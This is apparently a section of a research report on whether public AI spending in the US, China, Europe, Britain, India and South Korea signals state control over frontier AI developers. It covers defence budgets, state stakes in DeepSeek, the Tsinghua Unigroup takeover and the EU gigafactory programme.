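In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a $1.1 trillion defence bill by 34 votes to 27 and left the $350 billion to the reconciliation process, according to MeriTalk. The House version of the annual defence policy bill also omitted the $350 billion, and defence officials said they could adjust their plans if the money never came (MeriTalk). The Senate Armed Services Committee based its own policy bill on the president's regular request. None of these decisions was a vote against military data centres, but each committee advanced its bill without them.

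House Republicans published their plan for a reconciliation bill on 15 July. It allowed up to $95 billion, mostly to pay for the war with Iran, as described in Roll Call's *GOP budget blueprint targets Iran war, farm aid and elections* (2026). The Armed Services Committee could spend $60 billion and the Intelligence Committee $13 billion, and the rest was for farm aid and election security. Had the Pentagon's priorities all shrunk in proportion, AI infrastructure would have received about $7.9 billion of the $60 billion:

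$60 billion × (46 ÷ 350) ≈ $7.9 billion

That calculation is generous, because funding the war took priority. The Intelligence Committee's share might have included classified AI work, but the amount, if any, is unknown.

The House adopted the plan by two votes, but the Senate did not vote on a plan before the November elections, according to *Trump pushes $350B military bill* (Mesa, 2026). Democrats won control of Congress starting in January. On 12 November, Trump urged Senate Republicans to pass the full $350 billion "IMMEDIATELY", before the new majority took over.

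The resistance came largely from his own party. *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (Santaliz, 2026) reports House Republicans saying that the Senate's version had no chance of passing unless spending cuts offset it. Several did not want to spend their last weeks in power adding to the national debt, and Republican leaders could not get enough members to attend votes. Senate Republicans worried that a search for savings could reopen the previous year's fight over cuts to Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes.

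Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen". He added that any smaller bill would have to cover the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget (Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026)).

These objections were about debt, Medicaid and the cost of war. Congress never separately debated whether the state should own frontier-scale computing, so the package's failure does not show that Congress decided against it. The request is still some evidence of what defence officials wanted in April. Under the coding rule, a request is not a binding commitment, so fiscal 2027 so far contains no jump in spending on government-owned compute.

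### Whether any of the $46 billion survived

In November Senate appropriators saved nearly $69 billion of the package by moving it into their regular defence bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the bill, *Defense, 2027*, gives amounts for the main items.

| Item in the Senate bill | $ billion |
|---|---|
| New multi-year contracts for munitions | 40.6 |
| Golden Dome missile defence | 9.4 |
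| F-35 fighter aircraft | 5.7 |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | 3.0 |
| Counter-drone task force | 2.0 |
| Remainder of the $69 billion | About 8 |

AI data centres are not among the main items. If all the munitions and drone money in the table counts towards the $69 billion, about $8 billion remains. This is a rough upper limit on what the committee could have transferred to data centres, and it is less than a fifth of the request. The true figure is probably far lower, and may be zero, because the committee also funded other weapons from the reconciliation request, including a new air-to-air missile.

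The committee had little room for new programmes. Its bill totals $25 million less than the president's regular request but adds about $92 billion for munitions, drones, missile defence and other priorities, so the committee had to cut roughly the same amount elsewhere. Funding an AI programme that had no money in the regular request would have required further cuts. Drones did receive $3 billion of the $53.6 billion.

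The Senate bill was not law either. On 30 November both chambers had not finished the annual spending bills, and a temporary law was keeping agencies open until 11 December (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Appropriations Committee, expected another extension into February or March. Such an extension normally continues the previous year's funding. The Sovereign AI Infrastructure line received nothing in fiscal 2025 or 2026, according to Defence Blog, so it would normally receive nothing under an extension.

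Congress could make an exception, and the White House sent lawmakers a list of additions it wanted in the next extension, including more defence money and funds for Golden Dome. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a first procedural step towards a single year-end bill that would combine temporary funding with the defence policy bill. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, report that senators were discussing new money to replace used munitions, along with limits on offensive operations against Iran. Their account of the talks does not mention data centres.

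If Congress passed full-year appropriations in March 2027, it would be eleven months after the request. If the Pentagon then committed the money as slowly as it did after the 2025 law, half would still be uncommitted in early 2028, and builders would need more time after that to finish the sites. Officials could impose controls on AI companies at any point in those two years.

### The Energy Department's laboratories

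The Energy Department has run very large scientific computers for longer than the Pentagon has. Its national laboratories design nuclear weapons and do much of the government's physics research, and private contractors or universities run most of them for the government. In November 2025 Trump ordered the department to begin the Genesis Mission, which is meant to connect the laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in a single research platform.

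For fiscal 2027 the department asked Congress for $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers, and the House left the money out. In July 2026 the department announced more than $5 billion. The announcement does not show that Congress had provided new money or that all of it would come from the state, so it should not be read as a fourfold increase over the supercomputer request.

The department can also obtain machines without buying them outright. In October 2025 it announced two systems at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, built with the chipmaker Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle. The larger, Solstice, was to have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and the smaller, Equinox, 10,000. It also announced two systems, Lux and Discovery, for Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, in a partnership with the chipmaker AMD worth about $1 billion in public and private money. Officials said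 at the time that the companies would supply the Oak Ridge machines and the capital, the department would host the machines, and both sides would share the computing power.

A supercomputer can therefore carry a laboratory's name without belonging to the state. Such machines should be recorded as state-hosted, along with the share of computing time that the laboratory can allocate. Hosting gives officials physical custody of the equipment and control of the site, which renting cloud capacity would not. But a company that has paid for the chips will expect to use them, and its contract with the department would determine whose work took priority.

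Such partnerships make appropriations a less reliable signal. The House could refuse $1.2 billion for new supercomputers while the laboratories' access to AI computing continued to grow, because private companies had taken on part of the cost. A forecaster would see the change in the laboratories' hosting agreements before it appeared in the budget, if it ever did.

### Contracts with frontier companies

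The Pentagon's direct contracts with AI developers are much smaller than these plans. The four 2025 agreements have a combined ceiling of $800 million, or 1.7 percent of the infrastructure request, and the Pentagon is known to have committed far less.

The companies' models nevertheless spread quickly through the department. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial chatbots to its staff of about three million, starting with Google's Gemini. It later added models from xAI and OpenAI. After the Pentagon broke with Anthropic in February 2026, OpenAI soon agreed to supply models for classified networks. The amounts obligated in 2025 would not have predicted either change, and the known value of the contract involved in the break with Anthropic was a tiny fraction of the defence budget.

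AI developers could earn more from the military through future infrastructure spending, either by licensing models to run in the government's own data centres or by receiving some of the money for contractor-owned capacity. Cloud companies such as Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon could take most of the money for contractor-owned capacity because they already rent out data centres. The contracts that make the armed forces most dependent on a developer's model may therefore not name the developer, and an analyst would have to look for it among the subcontractors.

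### The Pentagon's investment funds

The reconciliation package also contained money for buying stakes in companies. The Department of War asked for $1.0 billion to start a National Security Investment Fund, as part of Trump's plan for a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned fund that invests for profit). The fund could invest in AI hardware, quantum computing, minerals, energy, communications and manufacturing. The stated purposes do not include frontier AI developers, although the list might be broad enough to cover them.

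The Office of Strategic Capital, which the Pentagon describes as its internal investment bank, lends money and does not need shares to do so. The Pentagon sought $20 billion for it in the package and another $216 million in the regular budget, compared with about $1.5 billion in fiscal 2026. The $20 billion is a credit subsidy, the government's estimate of what its loans will eventually cost it after repayments and defaults. The loans themselves can be much larger. Congress authorised up to $200 billion of lending in 2025, and $20 billion would support all of it if the expected cost averaged 10 percent:

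$20 billion ÷ $200 billion = 10%

Borrowers could thus owe the government ten times the amount in the budget line. Counting only appropriations would understate the government's leverage over them, especially if the loan contracts gave officials a say in major decisions.

The Economic Defense Unit, which has a budget request of $189 million, would coordinate these tools. The Department of War's description of the unit's work lists three sources of money for taking ownership stakes, under the heading "Equity and Direct Investment". The new investment fund is the smallest of the three.

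| Source that could buy stakes | Request, $ billion | Main stated uses |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Investment Fund | 1.0 | Supply chains, energy, AI hardware and other technologies |
| Defense Production Act purchases | 30.0 | Minerals, weapons parts, microelectronics, batteries |
| Industrial base programme | 40.6 | Minerals, missile suppliers, manufacturing |

Only part of the $71.6 billion would buy shares, since the two larger programmes also pay for factories, stockpiles and purchase commitments. Even so, tracking only the fund with "investment" in its name would cover little more than 1 percent of the money that could be used to buy shares. The emphasis on minerals and missiles suggests that the Pentagon planned to invest in suppliers of materials and equipment, some of which AI companies also need, rather than in the companies that train models.

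All three requests were stalled in the same package as the data centres. If Congress starts the investment fund, later budgets may not show its purchases. The Pentagon wants a single appropriation, after which the fund would finance itself from its returns and from selling or leasing government assets. For example, it could buy a stake in an AI company in 2029, two years after its last appropriation, without a new vote on spending. A forecaster would therefore have to follow the fund's accounts.

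## China's state funds, compute programme and hold over AI companies

Chinese state investors supplied about 27 percent of the money that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, raised in October 2026, up from 2 percent in its first funding round, completed that June. The technology outlet 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) gives both figures, which come from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. Chinese officials had the power to keep DeepSeek's models from the public before the company released its first one, so a forecaster who tracked only money would take the jump as a warning of state control that partly existed already.

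### How public money reaches AI companies

Much of the Chinese public money that goes to AI companies buys shares. A ministry, province or city puts money into a guidance fund, a state investment fund that takes shares alongside private investors. The guidance fund often invests in smaller funds, whose managers then choose the companies. *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes these layers of national funds, local vehicles, state-owned companies and privately managed funds. According to data Chen cites, state-affiliated investors supplied over 90 percent of the committed capital tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021. A private manager on a start-up's list of shareholders may therefore be investing mostly public money.

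Chinese cities and provinces often open new funds. 姚 (2026), in *一周产业基金｜银行系AIC加码早期投资；沈阳发布10亿元AI基金*, covers several from a short period in September. Shenyang launched an AI fund of 1 billion yuan (about $150 million at late-2026 rates). A Shenzhen state investor and an arm of the Bank of Communications set up a technology fund with a target of 2 billion yuan and a first instalment of 600 million yuan. Fujian province added a fund to a pilot scheme that turns grants into investments. If that scheme spreads, the state will acquire more shares without spending more or seeking more control, so a forecaster should check whether a new stake has replaced a grant.

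Local officials have often invested on condition that a company brings offices, jobs or tax revenue to their area, although the central government told them in January 2025 not to set up funds for that purpose. State-backed investors in Hangzhou have put hundreds of millions of yuan into the AI company 01.AI, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment worth hundreds of millions* (2026). A condition about location would let a city influence where engineers work but not what they build.

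The largest national pool of money is the chip fund, which invests in semiconductor companies. Its third phase began in May 2024 with registered capital of 344 billion yuan. Six state-owned banks promised 114 billion of that and could pay it over ten years. A national AI fund followed in January 2025 with 60.06 billion yuan. According to a tally by the trade outlet 战投观察, *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), 60 billion of that comes from the chip fund's third phase, so adding the two funds' totals would count that 60 billion twice.

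| Programme | Pledge or target, billion yuan | Known payments, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Chip fund, third phase | 344 | Unknown |
| National AI fund | 60.06 | About 5.4 invested in companies |
| China Internet Investment Fund | 100 | 30.1 paid in by its backers |
| China Mobile's industry fund | 26 | Unknown |
| National venture capital guidance fund | 1,000 over 20 years | Unknown; the central government committed an initial 100 |
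| Bank of China finance for the AI industry | 1,000 over five years | Unknown |

The two payment figures measure different things. The China Internet Investment Fund has received 30.1 billion yuan from its backers, some of which may not have been invested yet. The 5.4 billion yuan is what outsiders can trace from the national AI fund into companies. It equals 9 percent of that fund's capital after 21 months, though some investments may be undisclosed. At a press conference in October 2026, an industry ministry official confirmed that the national AI fund had begun investing but gave no names or amounts.

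财新网's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) identifies three of the fund's direct investments, all in model developers. The fund put about 980 million yuan into DeepSeek and 1.4 billion into Kling, the video-generation business of the app company Kuaishou, and joined a funding round for Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models. Chinese AI companies raised more than 300 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026). The fund's known investments since it began total less than 2 percent of that amount.

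The Bank of China's trillion yuan is mainly credit, which borrowers have to repay, so counting it as spending would greatly overstate the cost to the state. The bank still gains some leverage over borrowers because it can refuse to renew their loans.

### Computing vouchers and the national network

Some cities also subsidise computing directly. A company that rents AI chips from a data centre pays part of the bill with a computing voucher funded by the city. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of these vouchers in July 2025. The company decides what to train, but the city can restrict which data centres accept the vouchers.

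The central government's larger project is a national computing network. Since 2022 it has encouraged companies to build data centres in eight hub regions, several of them in the west and north, where land and electricity are cheap. By the middle of 2024 direct investment in the hubs had reached 43.5 billion yuan, and officials put the total, including the further investment this attracted, at more than 200 billion yuan. The government eventually aims to connect the sites so that users can send work to whichever has spare capacity.

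China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 takes this further. The Cairo Review highlights its language on state purchases of computing services, compute leasing, model evaluation, risk management throughout a model's life, and national monitoring and "dispatch" of computing. The agency that supervises the central government's companies is also pressing them to invest more in compute. Dispatch matters most for control because an office that can see which data centres are idle and assign work to them already has much of what it would need to refuse work or put one developer's training run ahead of another's. So far the plan only sets out a direction. Ministries and provinces decide later what to fund, and the largest technology companies still run their own data centres.

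### Controls that cost the state little

Most of the Chinese state's power over AI developers needs hardly any public money.

| Instrument | What officials can do | Control scale | Cost to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model registration | Delay or refuse a public release | 2 | Staff and testing |
| Party committees | Learn of plans and pass on guidance | 1 | Almost none |
| Golden shares | Appoint a director and veto some decisions | 2 | About 1 percent of a subsidiary |
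| Travel limits | Keep important staff in the country | 2, over people | None |
| Takeover reviews | Block or undo a foreign purchase | 2, over ownership | None |
| Pressure to use domestic chips | Influence which hardware a company uses | 3 where companies comply | Some subsidies |

Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Testers check, among other things, how the model answers politically sensitive questions. More than 700 services had registered by the end of 2025. The rules exempt research and services that the public in China can't use, so the level 2 score applies to public release, not training.

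Communist Party rules call for a cell in any company with at least three party members, and company law requires firms to accommodate it. In a private company the cell rarely has a formal vote on business decisions, but it gives officials a way to learn the company's plans (level 1) and to pass on requests that managers may find hard to refuse.

The Chinese golden share resembles the American one at U.S. Steel, but it usually includes a small stake. In April 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, one of them the China Internet Investment Fund, took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors, reportedly for about 2 million yuan. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is also one of China's largest AI developers. An affiliate of the same fund took 1 percent of an Alibaba media subsidiary in January 2023. The rights mainly concern online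 content, and it is unclear how far they extend to AI models. The national AI fund paid 980 million yuan for about a quarter of one percent of DeepSeek in its first funding round, far more than the ByteDance stake and board seat cost.

China's limits on travel by AI staff are often informal. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed their passports to the company's parent. Takeover reviews are more formal. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a developer of AI agents with Chinese founders and headquarters in Singapore. The Chinese state reversed the sale without buying a share in Manus. Its regulators demanded that Meta undo the purchase, and by August 2026 Manus was preparing to operate independently again,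 according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Resolve in the AI Race* (2026).

The Chinese government comes closest to directing AI companies when it pressures them over which chips to use. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. The training runs kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to chips from Nvidia, the American market leader, for training and used Huawei's to run the model. Officials later told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's products and ordered new state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips. Some local governments also cut electricity bills for data centres with domestic chips, one of the few cases where public money directly supports a government control.

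These efforts have had limited effect on DeepSeek. During the four months of its second funding round, the Chinese price of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, more than five times the price in most countries. According to 智东西, this was one reason DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target. That suggests the company had not given up on foreign chips.

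Fair scores for a leading developer are therefore 2 for public release in China, 1 for training, and between 2 and 3 for the choice of hardware.

### Tsinghua Unigroup

The restructuring of the chip group Tsinghua Unigroup is China's clearest recent example of heavy state investment followed by a state-led takeover. The state initially held 51 percent of the group through Tsinghua University, and a company controlled by the chairman, Zhao Weiguo, held the other 49 percent. But Zhao ran the group much like a private buyout firm. Unigroup bought two Chinese chip designers in 2013 and 2014, and in 2015 it tried to buy the American memory-chip maker Micron for $23 billion.

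State institutions financed Unigroup's expansion. In February 2015 the chip fund agreed to invest up to 10 billion yuan, and the state-owned China Development Bank offered up to 20 billion in loans. In March 2017 the fund raised its offer to as much as 50 billion yuan and the bank to as much as 100 billion. Unigroup also borrowed heavily from other lenders, and by 2020 it had liabilities of about 200 billion yuan. That November it defaulted on a 1.3 billion yuan bond, less than 1 percent of the financing the two state institutions had offered in 2017.

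A creditor bank asked a Beijing court to restructure Unigroup in July 2021. Two investment firms, Wise Road Capital and JAC Capital, led a consortium that offered 60 billion yuan, much of it from state-owned and local-government investors. Zhao objected publicly and claimed the deal would cost the state more than 70 billion yuan in assets. The court approved it anyway, and the consortium took over all of Unigroup's shares in July 2022. Around the same time, investigators detained Zhao and opened a case against the head of the chip fund. In May 2025 a court gave Zhao a suspended death sentence for corruption.

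Under the coding rule, the case reaches level 3 in July 2021, when the court process took decisions about the group away from its chairman. The lead time depends on which funding pledge counts as the jump.

| First jump | Lead time | Warning within five years? |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 agreement | 6 years 5 months | No |
| March 2017 agreement | 4 years 4 months | Yes |
| Neither, because both were ceilings | None | No |

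If the 2015 agreement was binding, the first row follows the rule most closely, and Unigroup would be another false negative. Unigroup's debts would have given a better warning. State money made it easier for the company to borrow, and its default then gave officials a reason and a legal route to replace the management, much as bankruptcy did at Rolls-Royce. The ownership share would have misled a forecaster from the beginning, because Zhao had more power over Unigroup with 49 percent than the university did with 51.

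### State shareholdings in DeepSeek and Alibaba

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, took precautions that would make a similar takeover difficult. *DeepSeek或已敲定500亿元首轮融资；星海图联合凯辉基金发起创业伙伴计划* (可, 2026) reports that Liang put in about 20 billion yuan of the roughly 50 billion in the first round. Most outside investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, which *China’s DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure* (The Business Times, 2026) calls unusual. They gave up their votes and agreed to keep their shares for five years unless the company goes public sooner. Only the national AI fund was exempt. It invested directly and received about 0.28 percent, according to company records cited in *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (东方财富网, 2026).

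State investors took a larger part in the second round. They included the state-owned telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom, the insurer China Life and two securities firms, which put in between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan each. The national AI fund added only another 1 billion. The 27 percent in the headlines is the state's share of the money raised and not of DeepSeek itself. Company records in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) show that the second-round investors together hold 17.3 percent of the company, through another partnership. If they all paid the same price per share, the state's part of that is:

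17.3% × 27% ≈ 4.7%

The AI fund's first stake, diluted by the new shares, adds about 0.2 percent. The state therefore owns about 5 percent, or somewhat more if some of the private funds manage public money. If the second partnership works like the first, nearly all of that 5 percent has no voting rights.

The jump from 2 to 27 percent also has ordinary explanations. DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target partway through and needed more investors with billions of yuan to spend, and state-affiliated institutions dominate Chinese private equity. The 27 percent is low compared with Chen's figure of 90 percent for committed capital, although the two figures measure different things. DeepSeek has raised its money by selling shares, so it has no large bond on which a default could bring in a court, as happened at Unigroup.

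State investors have also bought stakes in other developers. The national AI fund owns about 1.14 percent of Kling's Chinese business. A fund linked to the national social security system appeared among Moonshot's shareholders in July 2026, according to 鞭牛士's *多只国资基金等入股月之暗面* (2026).

Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, depends on state investors even less. In February 2025 it said it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing over three years, more than six times the capital of the national AI fund. Yet the state had already gained influence over the company through regulation. In November 2020 regulators halted the public share offering of its financial affiliate, Ant Group, two days before trading was due to start. Ant then had to reorganise under their supervision, and in April 2021 Alibaba paid a competition fine of 18.2 billion yuan.

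### Steering or centralisation

Whether Beijing will go further is disputed. The Cairo Review essay predicts that it will keep steering AI companies rather than take them over, because a takeover could damage them. A leading developer depends on engineers who can leave for a competitor, on quick decisions and on contact with researchers abroad. If officials ran it, it might lose its best people and fall behind, even with more chips than anyone else. The essay cites official policies on attracting talent, reforming pay and supporting private firms as evidence that Beijing knows this. It concludes that the main risk in China is that supervision will gradually become heavy enough to stifle the companies.

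The essay gives five conditions under which Beijing might consider harder measures:

- a developer becomes indispensable and resists guidance;
- a model causes a serious accident or political incident;
- a war, an acute crisis or sanctions threaten access to computing;
- the United States reaches a dangerous level of capability while China still relies on private firms whose aims differ from the state's;
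- developers move their computing or financing abroad in ways that officials can't accept.

None of the five is a change in public spending.

The other forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In it, export controls leave China short of chips, and in mid-2026 its leaders decide they have too few to keep dividing them among competing companies. They begin to merge the leading research teams around one developer, loosely modelled on DeepSeek, and build a huge secure data centre beside a nuclear power station. More than 80 percent of China's new AI chips soon go to that site. This would be level 3 or 4 on the control scale, and the chip shortage would have caused it, whatever the size of the AI budget.

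By late 2026, leading Chinese developers were still raising money and buying computing separately. DeepSeek was reportedly building its own large data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia (Global Times, *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round*, 2026). It would hardly need to pay five times the foreign price for Nvidia servers if officials were sending most new chips to a single state site, so the scenario has been wrong about the timing so far. Its central mechanism is still plausible, since chips remain scarce and developers are paying high prices for them. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that officials had begun to intervene in how SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, divided its output among customers, giving Huawei priority.

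The disagreement depends on whether chips or talented people are harder to replace. If ten developers each have too few chips to train a frontier model, pooling their chips could make one possible, and that might be worth losing some engineers. Limits on travel reduce the loss, because engineers who can't easily leave the country have fewer alternatives. If each of the largest developers can still get enough chips, a merger would mainly remove the competition between them. The evidence from 2026 favours steering, since private companies could still find the chips and the money. It is a weaker guide to what Beijing would do if the supply of foreign chips stopped completely.

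The two forecasts are also partly compatible, because officials could leave every company in private hands and still decide who gets chips and computing time. Such a system would reach level 3 with a state ownership share close to zero, and it fits both the steering argument and the five-year plan's language about dispatch.

### What a rise in Chinese spending could tell an observer

Chinese spending can no longer predict level 2 control, because officials already have that degree of control over public releases. DeepSeek released its first model in November 2023, when the registration rules were already in force. If its funding rounds are used to estimate the cost of its planned work, state money first passed the coding rule's one-quarter threshold in October 2026, about three years after the control began to apply to it (a lead time of about minus three years).

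A rise in spending could still indicate level 3 or 4, depending on what the money buys. Another 100 billion yuan for guidance funds would probably mean more minority stakes in more companies. It might show only that private investors had become cautious, or that cities were competing for start-ups. The same sum spent on a state training cluster and researchers to use it would be much stronger evidence. Loans fall in between, because they matter mainly when a borrower gets into trouble.

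The terms of an investment can affect state control more than the amount. If the state investors in DeepSeek's next round supplied a smaller share of the money but received votes and a seat on the board, the spending figures would fall while the state's control increased. Chip allocation could produce an even larger gap between spending and control, because officials who tell SMIC or Huawei which developers to supply don't need to buy any chips.

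## Public AI programmes in Europe, Asia and the Gulf

Few governments outside the United States and China have a domestic frontier developer they could take control of, but many still spend on AI. The EU, Britain and India mostly pay for shared computing. South Korea, Japan and France support selected companies that build national models. In Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia, the state owns the AI developer or its main investor.

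The conditions attached to public AI funding are probably the best evidence of its purpose. A government that wanted to control frontier development would demand a say over what a company trains or releases. If it mainly feared dependence on American companies, it would care more about who owns the chips and whose courts can demand the data. Ordinary industrial policy tends to come with conditions about jobs, start-ups and where sites are located.

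### The EU's AI factories

The EU buys supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body it runs with more than thirty countries. Some of these machines are the core of its "AI factories", public computing centres whose staff help start-ups and researchers train and use models. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists 19 factories and 13 "antennas", which give other countries remote access. The EU and the participating countries have committed more than €2.6 billion to them.

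EuroHPC's machines contained 30,324 GPUs in January 2026, and another 27,104 were on the way, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026). The chips already running were spread across eight systems, and some were several years old. A public body decides which projects get time on the machines, but it has little power over a company that can rent chips elsewhere.

The EU can spend more on supercomputers without increasing its total budget. The European Commission's July 2025 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Bijlagen bij COM(2025)414* (2025), would give EuroHPC an extra €115 million for 2025, €586 million for 2026 and €190 million for 2027. All €891 million would come from other EU programmes, including about €100 million from research on climate, energy and transport, and €305 million from a research programme that already covered digital technology. Some of that €305 million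 may therefore have been meant for AI already.

### The gigafactories

The planned gigafactories are much larger, and the public would not own them. Under EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), industry-led groups would build seven sites, each costing at least €4 billion to €5 billion, and public bodies would buy computing time from them. The call measures chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022.

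| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Maximum EU money per site, both phases | €500 million | €1 billion |

Member states must at least match the EU's contribution, which can't exceed 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing equipment. Only the first phase has firm funding, with €1 billion from the EU and at least as much from the states. The EU's other €4 billion depends on its budget for 2028 to 2034.

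These sums are the definite public part of the €200 billion InvestAI announcement. DW (2026) puts the expected total for the gigafactories at more than €30 billion, with €10 billion of it public. The coding rule's threshold for a jump is one quarter, and the public shares are:

firm public money: €2 billion ÷ €30 billion ≈ 7%

all planned public money: €10 billion ÷ €30 billion ≈ 33%

The committed money alone would therefore not count as a jump, but the full amount would. The classification changes if the coder considers only the first phase, in which EU and national funding together could cover up to 34 percent of the equipment cost.

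No contracts had been signed by early December 2026. Bids for the large sites were due on 3 December, and EuroHPC JU had moved the deadline for medium sites to February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures. Operators then have up to 18 months to open their sites, and public funding starts only once the sites are open. Most of the €2 billion firmly committed would reach operators between 2028 and 2033.

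In return, a public governance body would have to approve major changes in a site's ownership and access deals with foreign users that raised security concerns. This is level 2 on the control scale, but it applies to a data centre and doesn't let officials decide how a customer trains a model or whether to release it. If a government needs one large block of chips to train its own model, the operator only has to make its best efforts to provide it. Between 40 and 50 percent of the computing time in the first purchase is for ready-made AI services, aimed mainly at public offices and small companies, so much of the money wouldn't pay for training.

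The EU's main stated reason for the AI gigafactories is to make European businesses less dependent on foreign technology providers. The European AI Forum supports this aim in *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter on behalf of more than 3,000 AI companies. The call requires operators to keep core operational data in the EU and shield it from foreign laws. But it also lets American cloud companies be major customers, and the services they sell from the sites may fall outside those rules. Open Future objects in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) that the customers large enough to make the sites profitable will probably include the companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce.

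Regional policy also shapes the gigafactory programme. In *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC JU expects the seven sites to be in at least seven member states. After expansion, the sites would together have at least 600,000 H100-equivalents, but a government trying to train the most powerful model possible would want far more of that compute at a single site.

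The EU's power over frontier developers comes from the AI Act, which its institutions agreed on in December 2023. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to general-purpose models for evaluation, fine their developers and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers are level 2 and apply to OpenAI and Google as well as to European companies. The EU did not give EuroHPC the power to support gigafactories until January 2026, two years after the agreement on the Act.

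### Britain's research computers and venture fund

Britain's AI Research Resource is a group of publicly funded supercomputers for academics and small companies. The largest, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and cost about £225 million. In its 2025 spending review, the government set aside £2 billion for its AI plans, partly to make the resource twenty times larger by 2030. Spread equally over four years, the £2 billion comes to £500 million a year.

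The Sovereign AI Unit invests in companies. UK Sovereign AI Fund's *Backing British AI Startups* describes a £500 million fund that makes investments from £1 million upwards and offers a company up to a million hours of GPU time. On Isambard-AI, that would be:

1,000,000 ÷ 5,448 ≈ 184 hours, or just under eight days of the whole machine

That could be very useful to a start-up, but it is far too little to train a frontier model. The fund says it invests on the same terms as private investors, so its shares probably give the state no special powers. In November 2026 it backed Fractile, a designer of AI chips, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). It had invested in another chip start-up that August. *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026) presents British funding as an admission that the country can't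 match the technology giants' cash and computing power.

The spending most relevant to control goes to the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, often before release. In October 2026 it received another £120 million, twice what the Sovereign AI Fund got in the same package, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Developers give the institute access voluntarily, so Britain is at level 1. The extra money pays for more and better testing, but it doesn't give officials the right to stop a release.

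The Treasury also says the package reduces dependence on other countries. But one of its largest items, a £100 million biosecurity laboratory, is to receive up to £200 million in privately funded credits for using OpenAI and Anthropic models. The credits would make the laboratory dependent on two American suppliers from the start.

### India's subsidised chips

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about 104 billion rupees over five years, then worth about $1.25 billion. Computing is the largest item, but the state owns few of the chips. Private data-centre companies offer them at agreed prices, and the government pays up to 40 percent of an approved user's bill. More than 38,000 chips were available this way by late 2025. The government also planned its own secure cluster of 3,000 newer chips.

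The mission received 10 billion rupees in the budget for the year from April 2026. That is half of what the government had originally budgeted for the mission the previous year, but 25 percent more than the revised figure of 8 billion, so the choice of baseline determines whether funding appears to have fallen or risen.

India briefly claimed level 2 control for reasons unrelated to public money. On 1 March 2024 the electronics ministry told companies to get explicit permission before offering unreliable or under-tested AI models to the public. Lawyers questioned whether the advice was binding, start-ups protested, and the ministry dropped the permission requirement two weeks later. In between, on 7 March, the cabinet committed more money to AI by approving the IndiaAI Mission.

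The mission seems intended to serve both industrial policy and independence. It gives Indian start-ups cheap computing, and gives selected companies more help to build models for Indian languages. One of them, Sarvam AI, received the use of 4,096 H100 chips in 2025. South Korea and Japan do some of the same things on a larger scale.

### South Korea's elimination contest

In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and the start-up Upstage, to build national AI models from scratch. The ministry planned to spend about 530 billion won (roughly $380 million) on chips, data and researchers for the teams. It also planned to review their work about every six months and drop teams until two remained.

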